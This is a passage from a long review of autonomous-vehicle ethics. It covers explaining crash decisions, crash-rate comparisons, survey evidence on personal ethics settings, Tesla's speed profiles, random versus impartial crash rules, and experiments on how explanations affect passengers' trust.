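- Where strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the AV should do what is practical, provided that it fully maintains safety.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and the AV may depart from it only within tight limits and for the sake of something more important.

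The interviews are a good source of reasons, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people hold them. The interviewers asked for predictions about the video, so only the experts who chose to offer moral views gave them. Many answers also depended on a driver being able to take over, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

The guidelines do not settle crash decisions in which somebody will probably get hurt whatever the car does. The car cannot "fully maintain safety" in those cases, and "safety first" does not specify whose safety comes first. Even in the video, the danger from overtaking would fall unequally on the cyclist, the passenger and an oncoming driver.

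Kozlovski doubts that more careful weighing would always settle such cases. Reasons often make several options acceptable without making one best or all of them exactly equal. More information or computing power would not help. If designers give every reason a number so that a car can compare them, they may be assuming a common unit of measurement that doesn't exist.

A planner that compares manoeuvres by adding up numerical penalties will nearly always rank one first, and an explanation that repeats its arithmetic will make the case for that manoeuvre look stronger than it was. An honest answer to a pedestrian's family might be that there were good reasons both to brake and to swerve, that the company had to choose a rule, and that a particular person chose this one for reasons the company can state.

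### The case for judging by results

A human driver who swerves into a cyclist often cannot reliably explain why. The driver may say "I thought the gap was clear" and sincerely believe it, but people are poor at identifying the causes of their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. A driver who had half a second to react is unlikely to explain the decision more accurately.

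In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people may be applying a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. People accept the reasons a judge or an official gives without asking to inspect their brain, although hidden biases may have influenced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues thought people should ask algorithms for the sort of explanation they accept from each other, in terms of aims and considerations, rather than a complete account of the machinery.

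A stronger version of the argument is that we should give up explanations altogether if they lead to more deaths. Of two fleets on the same roads, one might explain every decision and injure 30 people a year, while the other explains nothing and injures 20. Pedestrians who don't know whether they will be among the injured would have an excellent reason to prefer the second fleet. Doctors often make this choice. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, before anyone understood how.

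Automated cars may not require a choice between explanations and safety. A company can reconstruct a decision from its records after a crash, so explaining it need not slow the car's response. Requiring explanations would reduce safety mainly if it forced companies to use simpler software that drove worse, and engineers would have to determine whether it would.

The comparison with a startled driver also leaves out Goodall's point that an AV's designers have time to think. They are more like a hospital committee that decides in advance who will get the last ventilator, and people expect reasons from such a committee. Asking the designers why they gave the passenger's risk the weight they did is not a double standard, though demanding a complete account of how the software turned camera images into a movement of the wheel would be. Designers who trained a model without specifying such weights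 can still say what they rewarded, what they tested and which results they accepted.

Scott Robbins (2019) raised a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He argued that the principle of explicability demands explanations from AI systems, but the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A bank should give reasons for refusing a loan even if a clerk made the decision, whereas a machine that sorts letters by postcode only needs to sort them correctly.

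The "catch" in Robbins's title is that people who can judge an explanation would not need machine learning for the decision it explains. To check whether the explanation is acceptable, they have to know which considerations ought to count, and if they know this, they could write those considerations into ordinary software.

Some of a car's decisions need only a good safety record, while others call for reasons. Nobody can write down a rule that recognises a pedestrian in heavy rain, so engineers use machine learning, and the natural test is how often it succeeds. But anyone deciding how to divide danger between the pedestrian and the passenger would owe reasons. For that decision, designers can follow Robbins's advice and write the considerations down, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in the risk terms of their planner.

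The dilemma is less persuasive as an objection to checks on systems that learn the whole task, because people can often recognize an unacceptable consideration, such as a pedestrian's race, without being able to list every consideration that should count.

### What a crash rate shows

Driverless cars have produced impressive results so far. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash rate of its cars with that of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* covers driving without a human at the wheel up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo's published figures.

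The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's rate of such crashes with a reported injury was 96 per cent lower than the benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent, and those involving cyclists 82 per cent. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common than among human drivers.

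The company has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public, so others can check much of the work. The distance driven, 56.7 million miles, is still too short to say much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so that distance would average fewer than one death.

An overall crash rate also hides how a fleet shares out the danger that remains. In this invented example, two fleets replace the same human drivers and both cut injuries by 80 per cent:

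| Injuries per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the cars | 60 | 4 | 12 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Everybody is safer with either fleet than with human drivers. But pedestrians and cyclists suffer twice as many injuries with Fleet A as with Fleet B, and a headline about an 80 per cent reduction would not show this difference.

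Separate safety figures for each group of road users, like those that Kusano and colleagues published, show how risk is divided among the groups. They show that Waymo did not protect its passengers by making the streets more dangerous for pedestrians. They do not show what causes the division. If a fleet is safer for its passengers than for pedestrians, its software might give more weight to passengers' safety, or its cameras might work poorly at night. These faults need different repairs, and only the weighting would give a pedestrian grounds to complain of favouritism.

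A good safety record may not settle the matter for the public either. Renda predicted that citizens will give more weight to the lives AVs end than to the lives they save. This may be irrational, but a company that points to the people its robotaxis didn't hit has not obviously answered someone who lost a relative to one.

### An answer for the person or a tool for safety

Both views support investigating most crashes. Engineers need to know why a car failed to stop so that they can repair the rest of the fleet, and the injured person wants to know why it hit them. The views differ when an explanation can't improve safety. Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian a week before the company replaces all its software for unrelated reasons. Studying the old software won't prevent another crash. If explanations are only a tool for safety, nobody needs to explain this crash, but if Coeckelbergh is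 right, the family's claim to an explanation is as strong as ever.

The two purposes also call for different explanations. A data log that only engineers can read may be enough for safety, and the company could show it only to a regulator. A family needs an explanation it can understand, and might be satisfied with the reason for the general rule, which would not help an engineer find a fault. In either case the explanation has to be true, but the company may be unable to recover which factors determined its software's decision.

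The sides move closer once explaining a machine is separated from answering for it. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility. A company could print out every weight in its planner and still have nobody willing to defend them. An executive who could not say how the software recognises pedestrians might still justify putting it on the road by citing its tests and safety record, and that record would then be part of the answer to the injured person.

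A strong safety record would be a good answer to someone who asks why the company trusted software that nobody fully understands. But a pedestrian who asks why the car put them at risk to protect its passenger would need a further explanation, because a fleet can divide risk between passengers and pedestrians in several ways and still have an excellent record. The company would have to say how its cars divide that risk and defend the choice.

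## What people choose for themselves and what it costs others

Letting users choose a crash setting could make roads more dangerous, because many of them might protect themselves even if that put others at greater risk, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. It could also make roads safer if people who would refuse a car with a fixed setting were willing to use one they could adjust. The net effect depends on which settings people would choose and how many more of them would use automated vehicles. Researchers have mostly studied these choices by asking people about hypothetical cars.

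### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The best-known surveys are the six online studies in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. The researchers ran them between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. In the results below, "sacrifice" means that the car kills its own passenger to save pedestrians.

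| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative rides with you? (1–100) | Median 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects passengers |
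| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint of the scale |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy an AV with and without such a law? (0–100) | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

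Participants thought cars should minimise deaths and were happy for other people to have such cars, but were much less keen to buy one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring these cars might increase deaths overall, because it could delay the switch to a safer technology.

The figures 59 and 21 in the last study are ratings of likelihood, not percentages of people who would buy each car. The study compared a law that requires sacrifice with no law, and never offered participants a choice of settings, so it provides little evidence on whether a personal ethics setting would attract them. Every scenario involved certain deaths, whereas a real buyer would face a tiny risk of being in such a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured opinion at the very start of a public debate, and that the gap between the two ratings might not last.

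### Three settings in Britain and Japan

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing user choice. They surveyed 186 people in the UK in spring 2021 and 346 in Japan the following winter. Respondents imagined that in ten years an AV would cost the same as an ordinary car, have the same features and be safer. They then chose between a car that always saves the most people, one that always saves its occupants, one that always saves pedestrians, and one that picks at random between occupants and pedestrians.

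| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose to buy "save the most" | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Would choose to buy "save the occupants" | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Would choose to buy "save the pedestrians" | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Would choose "save the occupants" if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Would choose "save the pedestrians" if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74.3% |

These answers are much less selfish than Bracanović expected personal settings to be. Fewer than a quarter of respondents in either country chose to put the car's occupants first. The settings they wanted to buy largely matched the ones they thought every car should have, which were "save the most" in the UK (55.3 per cent) and "save the pedestrians" in Japan (54.6 per cent).

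But when British respondents imagined a young relative in the car, the share who chose to protect occupants more than doubled. Real buyers with children would probably think of them without prompting. Takaguchi and colleagues also suspected that their wording might have nudged people towards socially desirable answers.

Before hearing anything about settings, 74 per cent of British respondents and 82 per cent of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy an AV. The researchers later asked how likely they would be to buy one if every AV had to have the same setting. The share likely to buy fell to 47 per cent among British respondents if all cars had to save their occupants, and to 60 per cent among Japanese respondents if all cars had to save pedestrians. A rule to save the most lives lowered the average British answer from 5.13 to 4.14 on a seven-point scale, and the average Japanese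 answer from 5.66 to 4.17.

Takaguchi and colleagues inferred that uptake would be highest with a personal setting, but they never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. The 74 and 82 per cent figures come from people who had not yet thought about whom the car might kill. Having to think about this may explain some of the later reluctance, and a menu of settings would make buyers think about it too.

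Another of their results gives a better estimate. Only 23.1 per cent of British and 21.1 per cent of Japanese respondents were unwilling to buy a car under any of the three rules. The other 77 and 79 per cent would accept at least one rule, and might buy a car that let them select it. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the question assumed that everyone else's car would follow the same rule. If people chose their own rules, someone who wanted pedestrians to come first would have to walk among cars that put their occupants first.

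The survey also tested how much people would pay, by offering pairs of cars priced at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000, or the equivalent in yen. For the average British respondent, switching from "save the most" to "save the occupants" was as unwelcome as a price rise of about £3,170, and switching to "save the pedestrians" was as unwelcome as a rise of £10,700. For Japanese respondents, the switch to "save the pedestrians" was as welcome as a discount of £4,180. The £10,700 figure is somewhat doubtful because no two cars in the test differed by more than £8,000.

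### Polls on who should choose

Lin's figures on who should decide, 44 per cent for the passenger and 12 per cent for the manufacturer, match a poll of readers of a robotics website. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) also reports that 33 per cent wanted lawmakers to decide. Lin's version leaves this out and makes the poll look like a vote for personal settings. Millar's *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016) makes the same poll look like a vote against engineers. It reports that 77 per cent denied engineers the moral authority to decide, and that these people split almost evenly between favouring users and favouring policymakers.

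The poll is weak evidence for either conclusion. Its respondents were 93 men and 20 women, all self-selected readers, and the gap between passengers and lawmakers was about a dozen responses. In Millar's tunnel case, 64 per cent wanted the car to drive on and kill the child, but everyone was answering as the passenger and no one as the child's parent.

Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reports that 55 per cent of the reasons given for letting passengers decide appealed to passengers' freedom to make life-and-death decisions. People who preferred that lawmakers decide mostly wanted an impartial decision, a democratic one, or the same rule for every car. People who would let the car hit the child most often said the child was at fault for being in the road.

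Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked Australian adults about six dilemmas and told them the legal position in each. The most popular answer across the dilemmas was to choose at random among the justifiable outcomes. When Rafiee set that answer aside, respondents favoured sparing an innocent bystander, even in one case where this meant the car would carry its passenger off a cliff. The paper reports neither a sample size nor percentages, so readers cannot tell how strong these preferences were.

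### How extra users could outweigh worse settings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human driving costs 10 deaths per unit of travel. An AV with a mandatory setting costs 2, and half of all travel switches to it. An AV with a personal setting costs 2.2, because some users choose to protect themselves, but 60 per cent of travel switches. If $u$ is the share of travel that switches and $c$ is the AV's death rate, the total is

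$$D = 10(1-u) + c\,u$$

With the mandatory setting, this gives 5 + 1 = 6 deaths, and with the personal setting, 4 + 1.32 = 5.32. Fewer people die with the personal setting, even though its cars are more dangerous, because each unit of travel that leaves human driving saves about 8 deaths, while the worse settings add only 0.2 per unit.

The personal setting would lose its advantage only if its AVs caused more than about 3.3 deaths, which would make them two-thirds more dangerous than the mandated ones. If they caused 2.2, the personal setting would have the advantage once it attracted a little over 51 per cent of travel instead of 50. Takaguchi and colleagues measured a drop in willingness to buy that was far larger than this difference.

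The total conceals who dies, though. Suppose human driving kills 6 people in vehicles and 4 on foot or on bicycles, and users of personal settings shift some of the danger outwards:

| Deaths per unit of travel | Human driving | Mandated AV | Personal-setting AV | Total, half use mandated AVs | Total, 60% use personal-setting AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
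| Pedestrians and cyclists | 4 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 10 | 2 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.32 |

Here the personal setting saves lives overall, but slightly more pedestrians and cyclists die than under the mandate, so the people in the cars get all of the extra benefit. A pedestrian could agree that the personal setting saves lives overall and still object to the policy for that reason.

The argument also depends on many people still driving themselves. If everyone used AVs, the mandatory setting would result in 2 deaths and the personal setting in 2.2. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might allow personal settings at first and introduce a mandate once AVs had largely replaced other cars. They also suggested subsidies. If a subsidy raised the use of mandated AVs to 60 per cent, there would be 5.2 deaths, fewer than with the personal setting, and no one would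 have a selfish option.

A mandate can put people off AVs only if they know about it and care. Someone spending £20,000 on a family car may be more likely to do so than someone hailing a robotaxi, who is more likely to compare the fare and the waiting time. If so, the uptake argument for personal settings is weaker for robotaxis, the kind of AV that most people can use.

### What drivers can already choose

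Some drivers can already adjust how boldly their car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so a car using it isn't an AV. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lane as little as possible |
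| Standard | Drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The car keeps the last profile for the next trip. Tesla added the Sloth and Mad Max profiles in 2025, according to a copy of its release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. In the same update, a scroll wheel that had set an exact margin over the speed limit began to switch between profiles instead, so drivers choose a general style and the software determines the speed.

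In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the driver assistance system engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Later that month, drivers reported on social media that cars in the more aggressive "Mad Max" mode could exceed speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said that the driver was "fully responsible" for driving and obeying the law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

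Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the wider investigation had grown to 62 complaints by December. It concerns failures such as running red lights rather than the profiles in particular. In March 2026 the regulator gave Tesla still more time to answer some of its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

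A speed profile can move danger onto other people even though it contains no rule about whose injury matters more. Suppose a pedestrian is 13 metres ahead when a car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car stops with about a metre to spare. At 60 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The person in the faster car saves a little time, and the pedestrian bears most of the extra danger.

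Drivers notice a speed profile on every trip and can turn it down if it frightens them, and police can stop a car for speeding. But a crash setting might never take effect during the car's life, so its user would learn nothing from experience, and nobody outside the car could see which setting the user had chosen. NHTSA's answer to the Mad Max reports also depends on having a driver to hold responsible. Someone who chose an egoistic setting and then fell asleep in the back of an AV would have made a choice about other people's safety, but would not be driving.

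### Whether having options makes people feel responsible

Soltanzadeh and colleagues defended user settings partly because responsibility comes with control. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in a simulation of delivery drones. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. When the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

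People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. The number of options had no significant effect on how responsible participants thought the drone's developer was.

If car users reacted in the same way, a short menu of legally acceptable settings might make them feel as responsible as a continuous knob would, while a mandatory setting would make them feel less responsible. It is far from certain that they would react this way, because the participants were dealing with an emergency as it happened, whereas an AV user would choose a setting long before one. The ratings also measure only how responsible people felt, and people can feel responsible for things they could not control. Faas and colleagues warned designers against offering "pseudo-choices" that give people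 no real way to prevent harm. A crash menu might be close to a pseudo-choice if its users did not know how each setting affected a pedestrian's risk.

### What sales and usage data would settle

People in these surveys spent no money and put nobody at risk, and their answers changed a great deal when the researchers mentioned a relative. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warned against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect real situations. A survey can show which crash settings people find attractive or repellent when somebody describes them, but not whether a buyer comparing prices and boot space would think about those settings at all.

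A manufacturer could test fairly quickly whether an adjustable setting increases sales. It could offer the same car at the same price with a fixed setting in some randomly chosen regions and an adjustable one in others. If sales were about equal, the argument that user control increases uptake would fail. The manufacturer could also use the cars' logs to see how many owners ever opened the menu, which settings they chose, and whether they changed them when a child was on board. A robotaxi company could run a similar test with its riders.

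Tesla's speed profiles could already provide some evidence of what people choose when they save time and others share the danger. Researchers could measure what share of drivers leave the cautious default and how far they go beyond it. This evidence would be indirect, since a driver who picks the Mad Max profile also takes on more personal risk. Outsiders may find even basic safety data hard to obtain. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the data the agency collects.

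The harm to other people would take much longer to measure. If the example's unit of travel is a billion miles, its 10 deaths for human driving are close to the actual US rate of about 12. Distinguishing an AV that has 2 deaths per billion miles from one that has 2.2 would then take roughly 400 billion miles of driving with each, about 7,000 times the distance in the Waymo study. Researchers would have to rely on simulations, and on injuries and near misses, which are far more common than deaths.

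## Whether unexplained crash decisions seem arbitrary

An injured pedestrian who is given no reason for a crash decision cannot tell whether the car picked a path at random, the manufacturer is keeping the reason secret, or nobody can state it. People may find some of these more arbitrary than others.

Psychologists have studied this question indirectly, by asking people what a car should do, which choice is most moral, whom to blame and how much they trust a machine. None of the studies below measured how arbitrary a crash decision seemed to people, and those about crashes mostly tested random choice.

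### When people would let a computer draw lots

Bodenschatz and colleagues ran three studies, with 935 participants, on whether people would leave a painful choice to chance. In the first, students in Germany earned an average of €8.70 on a tedious task. One student in each group of four then had to wipe out one other member's earnings, wipe out the earnings of the remaining two, or let the computer choose with equal odds. Fifty students decided with real money at stake, and another 52 faced the same choice knowing that nobody would lose anything.

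The third study presented adults in the United States with two life-and-death cases. In the first, an empty AV gets into a fatal accident that is not its fault and must kill either one bystander on one pavement or two on the other. In the second, an algorithm can send the only available specialist to either a 50-year-old hospital patient with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance.

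| Case | Participants | Would harm the smaller number | Would draw lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' earnings, hypothetical | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Students' earnings, real | 50 | 48% | 46% |
| AV that must kill one or two bystanders | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% |
| Hospital with one specialist for two patients | 372 | Does not apply | 51.1% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues concluded that real consequences make drawing lots more attractive, but their figures support this only weakly. With groups of about 50, a gap as large as the one between 34.6 and 46 per cent would appear about one time in four even if the stakes made no difference. The evidence for a difference between the AV and hospital cases is stronger. Lots were more popular when neither option was clearly better, which fits the view that a fair draw is easiest to defend as a tiebreaker. But the two cases also differed in subject, and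 the researchers ran the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic.

People might draw lots to avoid deciding. To check this, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points for morality among three people who had faced the choice about real earnings. Half of the raters gave the most points to the person who drew lots, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to the person who took one member's money. Their average scores were close, at 45.1 and 43.6. Many people evidently find drawing lots morally respectable, but the ratings can't show why the deciders did it, because the raters were different people.

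*Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* (Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues, 2017) found a similar split in an online survey of 330 people. Slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right.

Participants in all of this work knew that a random draw was an option, so the results provide little evidence of how a random decision looks to someone who learns only that a car hit them. The participants were also not the people in danger. In the case about the bystanders, death is certain. People might judge a draw over a small risk of a broken leg quite differently, since participants in the surveys for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* considered both the probability and the severity of a collision.

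### What "equal treatment" asks a car to do

A car can ignore who people are without deciding at random. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about whom an AV should kill, did not offer this option. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes, and their choices suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men.

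Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine gave visitors no way to ask for equal treatment. They put simplified versions of its dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them the added option of treating both sides equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. Of those who had the added option, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally.

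Awad and colleagues, who designed the Moral Machine, replied that the wording had made equality attractive. They pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. They also had results from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Visitors most often chose the midpoint for sex, fitness and social status, but for age they still preferred to save the young.

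Equal treatment also leaves open what the car should do. If a woman is in its path and a man is beside it, a car that ignores sex could draw lots, stay on course, or alternate between hitting men and hitting women from one crash to the next. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) call all three rules impartial, meaning that certain facts about people don't influence the decision. They asked 102 people about nine dilemmas, each of which offered one of the three rules as an alternative to choosing a victim by age, sex or status.

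Participants chose the impartial rule 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 76 per cent when the rule was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to draw lots and 61 per cent when it was to alternate. Participants were never asked to choose between these rules, so the study does not show which they would pick from a full list. Still, the most popular rule resembles Hölzer's proposal to keep to the lane and brake.

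The results on age conflict sharply, and the format of the question probably explains part of the conflict:

| Study | The impartial option | Chose it on age | Chose it on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups' lives equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic | 61.1% | 92.6% |
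| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, draw lots or alternate | 41.2% | 89.5% |

Support falls as the option describes the killing more plainly. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Wording made much less difference on sex, where support never fell below 89 per cent. Many people seem to consider age a relevant reason for sparing someone, but hardly anyone thinks the same of sex.

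Support for drawing lots was 67 per cent in Paulo and colleagues' dilemmas but 31 per cent in Bodenschatz and colleagues' AV case. A simpler explanation for this gap is that one person dies either way in Paulo and colleagues' dilemmas, while a draw in the AV case risks killing two people instead of one.

Many people also consider fault relevant. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1 per cent wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. The result held in a web survey of about 19,000 people, but reversed when everyone was equally innocent or equally at fault. Many people would therefore probably object to a random draw between a careful pedestrian and a reckless one, even if it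 was impartial.

### Suspicion when a reason is missing

Experiments on lotteries cannot show how people react to a secret, and the nearest evidence comes from outside driving. Researchers have found that people imagine "phantom costs", meaning bad intentions or hidden risks, when somebody makes an overly generous offer without explaining it well. A 2026 experiment by Vonasch, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, used an offer of a cookie with two dollars attached, with the explanation that whoever was making the offer had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible when it came from a robot, so they suspected more phantom costs, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often.

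A free cookie is very different from a crash, but a family that gets little explanation from a robotaxi company might suspect a discreditable motive in the same way. The suspicion would be correct if the company had secretly put its customers first. But even if nobody could state the reason for the decision, the family might still assume that the company was hiding one.

People seem less suspicious when a machine only applies a rule that someone else has made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in this role, because they thought AI had no ulterior motives. A car that followed a published legal rule might benefit from this attitude more than one that followed its manufacturer's secret weights, because the manufacturer does have motives.

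People like a moral decision much less when the machine itself appears to make it. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited 242 people in the United States and Canada. Participants read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car, then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80. The difference was 1.6 standard deviations, twice the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large.

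Participants learned nothing about how the driver or the program would decide, so the result measures an objection to who decides rather than a demand for reasons. In further experiments on medical and military decisions, the aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion, but a car cannot ask for a human decision in the last second before a crash. If the aversion carries over to individual crashes, some of it might remain even after a complete and honest explanation.

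A reason can also make people angrier about a crash decision. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments by De Freitas and Cikara (2021) in which AVs that deliberately killed members of a particular social group provoked more outrage than AVs that chose at random. Participants objected even when the victims did not belong to the group they favoured. A manufacturer that disclosed such a rule could not be accused of keeping it secret, but would probably face more anger than if its AVs chose at random.

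People might be somewhat less angry if they blame the software. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of hiring decisions that discriminated by gender. If the finding in its title also holds on the road, a biased weight in the software could cause less outrage than a biased driver, even though the weight affects every car in the fleet.

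### Explaining an act and justifying it

An explanation can tell people why a machine acted without giving them a reason to accept the action. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* tested this difference in three experiments with 3,596 participants. In each experiment, a robot had to break one norm to keep another. The paper defines a justification as an explanation that also states which norms or values the action upheld.

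Justifications reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. They still blamed it for that choice, but credited it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

For the pedestrian in the brake-or-swerve example, an explanation might be that braking scored better than swerving. A justification might be that the company's cars do not shift danger onto people who were not already at risk. The pedestrian could reject that principle, but would at least know what to argue against. The experiments suggest that companies should offer justifications, although people may be less forgiving of a car that has injured them than of a robot in a story.

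Admitting doubt may attract more blame. In a pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, participants who did not already know the moral dilemma blamed a robot more for the same act when it expressed uncertainty. The uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the act was. One pilot study is slim evidence, but if a company also attracts more blame by admitting, as Kozlovski would sometimes want, that there were good reasons for either path, it will be tempted to sound surer than it is.

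### What passengers learn from explanations

Experiments with passengers and drivers vary explanations of driving more directly, although they mostly measure understanding and trust rather than fairness or blame. In an early experiment, Koo and colleagues (2015) gave people in a driving simulator messages about what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. According to a summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), people drove more safely when they received both kinds of message but preferred to hear only the reasons.

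The same thing happened when passengers had no driving to do. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divided 101 people in Britain into four groups and showed them 24 traffic scenes, drawn as sequences of still images. They imagined riding in the AV, and read captions that they took to come from it. Omeiza had in fact written the captions by hand. Each group saw a different kind:

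| Caption | What it told the passenger | Average quiz score out of 30 | Average rating of the explanation, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | What the car was doing | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| "Why" | The reason for doing it | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| "Why not" | Why the car did not do something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| "What if" | What would happen in other circumstances | 15.5 | 3.25 |

In the quiz, participants had to predict the car's next action, assess a scene and work out who had broken a traffic rule. The type of caption accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. "Why not" captions gave the best results overall, and their advantage was clearest in emergencies. They also beat every other type on the questions about who had broken a rule, which are the closest to what people ask after a crash. This supports Kozlovski's complaint that an answer is incomplete without the reason the car rejected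 the alternative.

Participants nevertheless rated the "why" captions highest, so a company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would pick a less informative kind.

Better understanding did not produce more trust. Trust in AVs mostly fell during the study, and people who did well in the quiz were no more likely to have gained trust than people who did badly. One participant wrote at the end that they "would prefer full control of the vehicle". The fall may be because some of the scenes ended in collisions that the car failed to avoid, and a passenger who has seen a car crash and understands why has grounds to trust it less.

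Other researchers have found more favourable effects. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper about when an in-car assistant should speak, summarises earlier work in which trust and understanding were higher when people were told why a car acted than when they were told only what it did. It also says that responses vary with perceived risk, culture, timing and whether the explanation is correct.

### When the explanation is wrong

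*What Did My Car Say?* tested incorrect explanations on 232 people in the United States, mostly young and nearly three-quarters of them women. They watched short simulated drives in which the car always drove well. They saw each drive three times, in random order, with a different explanation each time. In one drive, the car slowed for a pedestrian. In one showing it correctly said so, in another it said that it was braking for a cyclist, and in another it said that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

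| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0–10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car, 0–10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

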